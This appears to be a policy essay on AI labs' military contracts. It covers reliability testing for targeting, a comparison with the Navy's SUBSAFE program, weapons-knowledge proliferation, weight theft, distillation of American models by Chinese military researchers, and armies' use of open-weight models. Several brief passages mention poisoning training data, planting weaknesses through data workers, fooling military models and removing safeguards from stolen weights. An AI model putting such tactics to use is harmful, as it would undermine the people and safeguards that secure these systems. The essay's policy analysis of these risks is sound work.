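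The limits can be numerical. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than once in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the highest standard, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. Software can easily run that many trials, but they provide little evidence if they do not resemble the battlefield. Testers might also have to repeat the trials when the company releases a new model.

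AI companies mostly test models with general benchmarks or with "red teams" that try to provoke harmful answers. Khlaaf and West object that a good score on puzzles is no evidence that a model can safely help select targets, just as no aviation authority would certify a "generic" aircraft for every purpose. They also reject the argument that a model is safe enough if it makes fewer mistakes than a person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

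The Pentagon told DefenseScoop it would assess the models' risks and opportunities in its own use cases. Doing this well would meet part of the objection, since Khlaaf and West want tests for particular uses. Shanahan was also happy for people to experiment with the models, but he wanted evidence from both the companies' tests and the government's own that they were safe before anyone relied on them in operations.

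Many military uses don't need to be as reliable as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. If a model drafts a routine memo badly, someone can rewrite it. Khlaaf argues that small errors in office work can accumulate and end up in intelligence or military decisions. That is plausible for some tasks, but testing every email assistant as rigorously as a weapon would take time that testers need for more dangerous systems.

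On targeting, Khlaaf and West have the stronger case. People are supposed to check what the software proposes, but Toh and Ayoub warn that they may become too willing to accept it. The Pentagon's own principles also support Khlaaf and West. The directive on autonomous weapons repeats a 2020 commitment that the department's AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department will test its safety within those uses. An any-lawful-use term leaves the uses open. The military could still define and test each use before allowing it, but the contract would not require this.

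### SUBSAFE's conditions at AI labs

Few of the conditions that made SUBSAFE work exist at AI labs.

| Condition | Navy submarines | AI labs' military work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requirements | Written rules with few waivers | No agreed limit on failures, and contracts that allow any lawful use |
| Independent authority | Program managers cannot relax the rules alone | Outside evaluators can examine models, but companies and the Pentagon decide how to use them |
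| Protection from cost and schedule | Relatively immune to budget pressure | Competition between suppliers and orders to adopt AI faster |
| Learning from failures | Training based on past losses | Suppliers may never see failures on classified networks |

Submarines also differ from AI models in ways that no reorganization would change. SUBSAFE has a narrow task, and engineers know what a leaking pipe looks like. Submarines stay in service for decades, while AI labs often replace a model within months. The Navy also has a direct reason to prevent sinkings, because it loses its own sailors. Labs and the Pentagon have a less direct reason to prevent an AI model from picking the wrong target, because the victims are often foreign civilians.

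The labs cannot create most of these conditions themselves. The Pentagon could give cleared testers the power to set requirements for each dangerous use and to reject a model that failed them, whatever the program manager wanted. Its operational testing office could do much of this work, but Khlaaf said the Pentagon had cut that office in half.

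## What entry and exit mean for proliferation

Starting or stopping military work can also affect which other countries get a company's technology. Few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have sold their skills in the 1990s, though Western governments worried they would, and even a willing scientist could have taught a foreign program only part of what it needed. AI labs have less of this protection, because much of what they produce ends up in a file that anyone with access can copy.

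### Why weapons skill is hard to pass on

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the skill of designing nuclear weapons would die out if nobody practiced it or taught it to a new generation. The physics would survive in textbooks, but a country that wanted the bomb again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

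Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* takes some of its evidence from espionage. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original. The Soviet delay was partly due to wartime devastation and the need to produce plutonium, rather than a lack of tacit knowledge.

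They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The American designers insisted that their computer simulations could not replace human judgment, though designers have some interest in seeming irreplaceable. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the argument, also concedes that people can learn some of the necessary skills in civilian nuclear power, and that a crude bomb might need much less skill.

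Missing skills can delay a program without stopping it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iran had everything it needed to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of the centrifuges broke apart. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat unbalanced the machines. Iranian engineers eventually found the cause themselves, probably after losing some weeks.

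Biological weapons may depend even more on experience, because living organisms behave unpredictably. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that materials and expertise were not enough without good management and teams that worked well together. In an interview with Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*), she described how Vector, a Soviet center, hired leading virologists in the 1970s who needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them.

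The American and Soviet biological weapons programs both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites within their own countries, according to a review in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). A few emigrants starting again abroad would probably have done worse.

This helps explain why the collapse of the Soviet programs did less damage than many had feared. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Vector lost an estimated 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994, and Iran recruited aggressively. A few experts reportedly went to Iran. They could have helped an Iranian program avoid some mistakes, but they could not have brought the rest of their team.

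Another explanation, from Carrigan, is that countries that build nuclear weapons almost never recruit foreigners for important parts of the work. They send their own scientists abroad to learn and then bring them home. While the United States was paying Russian scientists to stay in Russia, Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Governments may have worried too much about scientists leaving and too little about foreigners coming to study.

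The argument has limits even for older technology. Johan Meyer's workshop in South Africa was building uranium enrichment equipment for Libya, so he didn't need to teach Libya how to enrich uranium.

### What can spread from an AI lab

Model weights are easy to copy. Klaus Fuchs's documents described a bomb that Soviet engineers still had to learn to build, but a set of weights is a finished product. The recipient needs computers and people who can run the model, but can skip the years of work that went into training it. An army that has only the weights may still struggle to train a better model.

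When a lab takes on military customers, it may put copies of its model weights on more networks, which gives thieves more places to steal them from, although those networks are often better protected than commercial ones. Leaving military work does not automatically remove the copies. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon and its contractors to delete the ones they had installed.

Training methods spread through papers, employees and products. In distillation, developers train a model, often a smaller one, to imitate a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had done this with outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The resulting models were small and specialized enough to run locally, according to *Chinese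 military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

A lab's decision to enter or leave military work makes little difference to distillation, because copiers collect the model's answers through the product the lab sells to everyone. Anthropic's limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude gave no protection against a Chinese researcher collecting Claude's answers. Detecting suspicious accounts would help more against distillation.

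AI lab employees also have tacit knowledge, such as how to tell why a training run is going wrong. This knowledge spreads slowly, and it is what makes an AI lab most like a weapons program. Military work also teaches some employees what soldiers need and how classified systems work. If a lab leaves military work, those employees keep that knowledge and become more attractive to its competitors.

The software that fits a model to a military task is probably the hardest part to copy. Toh and Ayoub describe how the Maven Smart System draws on phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors. Somebody who stole the code would not get the data, the connections to other military systems or the trained users. A lab that enters military work can help build such software, which remains after the lab leaves.

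### Armies and open weights

Some developers release open-weight models, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines as models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. A developer can attach conditions to the license, but it can do little to stop an army that ignores them.

Meta's license for Llama, its family of open-weight models, originally prohibited military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had nevertheless built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorized. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the foreign models used by China's military very likely included Meta's.

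Meta dropped its ban on military use for American national security work in November 2024. According to Hays, Pentagon agencies were already testing models from Meta and from Mistral, a French company that also publishes weights. The ban had mainly affected users who cared about complying with it, which did not include the Chinese military.

Chinese open-weight models soon became good enough that China's army had less need of Llama. In March 2025, FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* cited a newspaper report that the army was using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat work and exploring combat uses. That October, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* described dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months.

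Private companies won most of these contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, which builds its systems mainly on Huawei's chips. Open weights let such a company adapt a model for the army without the developer's help or permission. But some Chinese military researchers warned that DeepSeek sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that tests had used too few examples.

The three examples below from 2025 come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The other two come from a November 2026 congressional report summarized in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

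| Date | What the Chinese military asked for |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models from the company Zhipu for an office network, to be adapted for local use |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modeling with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images |
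| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Qwen |

These documents show what the army wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received or used. McFaul and Bresnick could not tell how widely the army had adopted AI, and the congressional report did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. But the requests for chips and servers show that an army still has to spend a substantial amount on hardware even when a model's weights are free.

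The same report found that the army had explored DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Developers cannot see what soldiers ask on such networks or cut off their access. People associated with a Chinese cyber intelligence unit had also visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not know what the visitors had discussed.

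The supply of open models kept growing. In November 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the state newspaper People's Daily, called it the world's largest open model. Although the source is state media, anyone can still check whether the weights are available.

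The Pentagon has also turned to open-weight developers. Its May 2026 agreements for classified networks included ones with the chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes open-weight models, and Reflection, a startup that plans to. Open weights are appealing after the dispute with Anthropic because a supplier cannot take them back.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warned in their report that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative as good and as cheap as the Chinese models, and recommended building one. But any army could download a strong American open model, as Chinese military researchers had done with Llama.

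### Whether commercial models spread military capability

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial AI models spread military capability simply by being widely available. They think policymakers have worried too much about whether AI will help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, and too little about surveillance and targeting, which armies already use AI for.

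Commercial models learn from text and images that include personal information about ordinary people. Khlaaf and colleagues think this information can help an army find and track people. Anyone with access to a model might therefore gain some of that ability, whether or not its developer works with a military.

They think trying to keep model weights secret is futile. An adversary can sometimes recover training data or parts of a model by studying the model's answers, and can train another model on those answers. They also reject rules based on how much computing power a company uses for training, because smaller models can sometimes match larger ones.

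In their view, military use creates another danger. An enemy can study the public version of a model to find ways of fooling the military version, or plant misleading material on the internet before the developer collects it for training. They recommend removing personal data from training sets and examining whether armies can build their own models without relying on commercial ones. They concede that even a purely military model could leak information through its answers.

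The distillation cases of 2026 support much of this argument. Because American models were on sale, Chinese military researchers gained something from them without stealing any weights. The House committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models, though their chairmen were using the report to argue for tighter restrictions.

Protecting weights still has value, because a small model trained on Claude's answers to military questions is much less useful than Claude. An army that stole the full weights could run the whole model, adapt it and remove its safeguards. The case for protecting weights is strongest for unreleased models, because outsiders cannot collect their answers to train on.

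The emphasis on personal data also seems misplaced. To strike a moving target, an army needs to know where it is now, and old web pages in a model's training data are a poor guide to that. Maven gets current information from sensors and phones. Models are useful mainly because they can sort through this information quickly, and they would keep most of that ability if personal data were removed from their training. Khlaaf and colleagues also acknowledge that the Israeli targeting systems they cite as a warning were not general-purpose models.

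Supporters of military work think it can slow proliferation. A government that depends on a lab has a reason to help protect the lab's weights, and can vet its staff, inspect its facilities and warn it about foreign hackers. Anthropic had to pass vetting for its security clearance. The House committees wanted the government to share more information about threats with AI companies and to punish illicit extraction.

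This is a good argument for cooperation on security but a weaker one for selling to armies. The government could help protect a lab's weights, or require the lab to protect them, without buying anything from it. A clearance also does little to prevent distillation, which happens through the commercial service.

Supporters also argue that powerful AI will spread anyway, so accountable states should have the best of it. Google made a similar case when it dropped its weapons exclusions. McFaul and Bresnick's finding that the Chinese army relies on models from China's commercial labs gives this argument some support. If chip restrictions slow those labs, they will probably slow the army too.

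A lead is worth less if competitors can quickly imitate the leading models or download something nearly as good. The argument also depends on the state being accountable in practice, and the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly answered Warren's questions about AI targeting. Democracies can still be more accountable than dictatorships, but secrecy narrows the difference.

Khlaaf and colleagues have the better case on the main point, because foreign armies so far seem to have gained more from products that anyone could use or download than from American labs' military contracts. A lab that refuses military work but publishes the weights of its best model may help foreign armies more than one that sells a closed model to the Pentagon.

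### Three ways to leave

A lab's departure could affect proliferation through its replacement, its staff or its search for other customers. Replacement has clearly happened, since other companies took over Google's work on Maven, and OpenAI and xAI replaced Anthropic there. Officials also hoped the May 2026 agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited.

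In both cases the departing lab kept its ability to do military work while its replacements gained experience, so exit increased the number of companies that could do the work. Most of this increase was in the United States, but the new suppliers can also export. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025, seven years after Google's employees protested against Project Maven.

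Evidence that departing staff have moved to defense firms is much thinner. The best-known resignations, such as Alex Turner's from Google DeepMind and Caitlin Kalinowski's from OpenAI, were protests against military agreements, so these people are unlikely to join an arms maker. Employees who liked the military work would be more likely to follow it to another company, as General Electric's aerospace engineers did when Martin Marietta bought their division.

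Skills can also pass to the military without anyone changing jobs. OpenAI's contract lets its engineers work alongside military commands, where soldiers and contractors can learn from them. By the time a lab ends its military work, the military may have learned much of what it wanted to know.

Russian arms makers took the third route, selling to other governments instead, when orders at home collapsed. AI labs sell to foreign governments too, but there is little sign that they do so to replace Pentagon business. Google signed its Nimbus contract with Israel while it was seeking more American military work. OpenAI started a program to help other countries build data centers and use its models in May 2025, a month before it won a Pentagon contract.

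Anthropic had much less financial reason than a Russian tank plant to seek foreign military customers, because it could do without the Pentagon's money. The risk of a company turning to foreign militaries would be greater if it were small, had built its whole business around one defense ministry, and then lost that customer.

### An AI counterpart to the science centers

Grants like those the science centers paid in the 1990s would mean little to engineers at leading AI labs, who have many civilian employers to choose from.

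Money might be more useful for giving AI researchers who leave a lab interesting work. They lose access to the lab's models and to large amounts of computing power. A public center could provide both for testing military systems, defending networks or protecting model weights. It could also employ people who already have security clearances, whom the Pentagon would need if it wanted independent testers.

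Well-paid engineers are only part of the workforce. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that many other people select, label and correct training data, and that an adversary could use these workers to plant weaknesses. Some earn little and have no reason to expect a lasting career in AI. Better pay and secure employment for those who handle military data might do more for security than another grant for senior researchers.

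A center would also have to decide whom to help. The American programs in Russia had trouble confirming who had worked on weapons. Identifying the AI engineers who pose a proliferation risk would be just as hard, because the same person may improve a model for both hospitals and armies.

If a large AI company failed and thousands of people lost their jobs at once, they would be more like the Soviet scientists, and temporary support might be worthwhile. But even a center that kept every engineer at home could not recover weights that someone had already copied. As long as the labs can hire most of the people they want, the first money would probably be better spent on protecting weights and detecting distillation.
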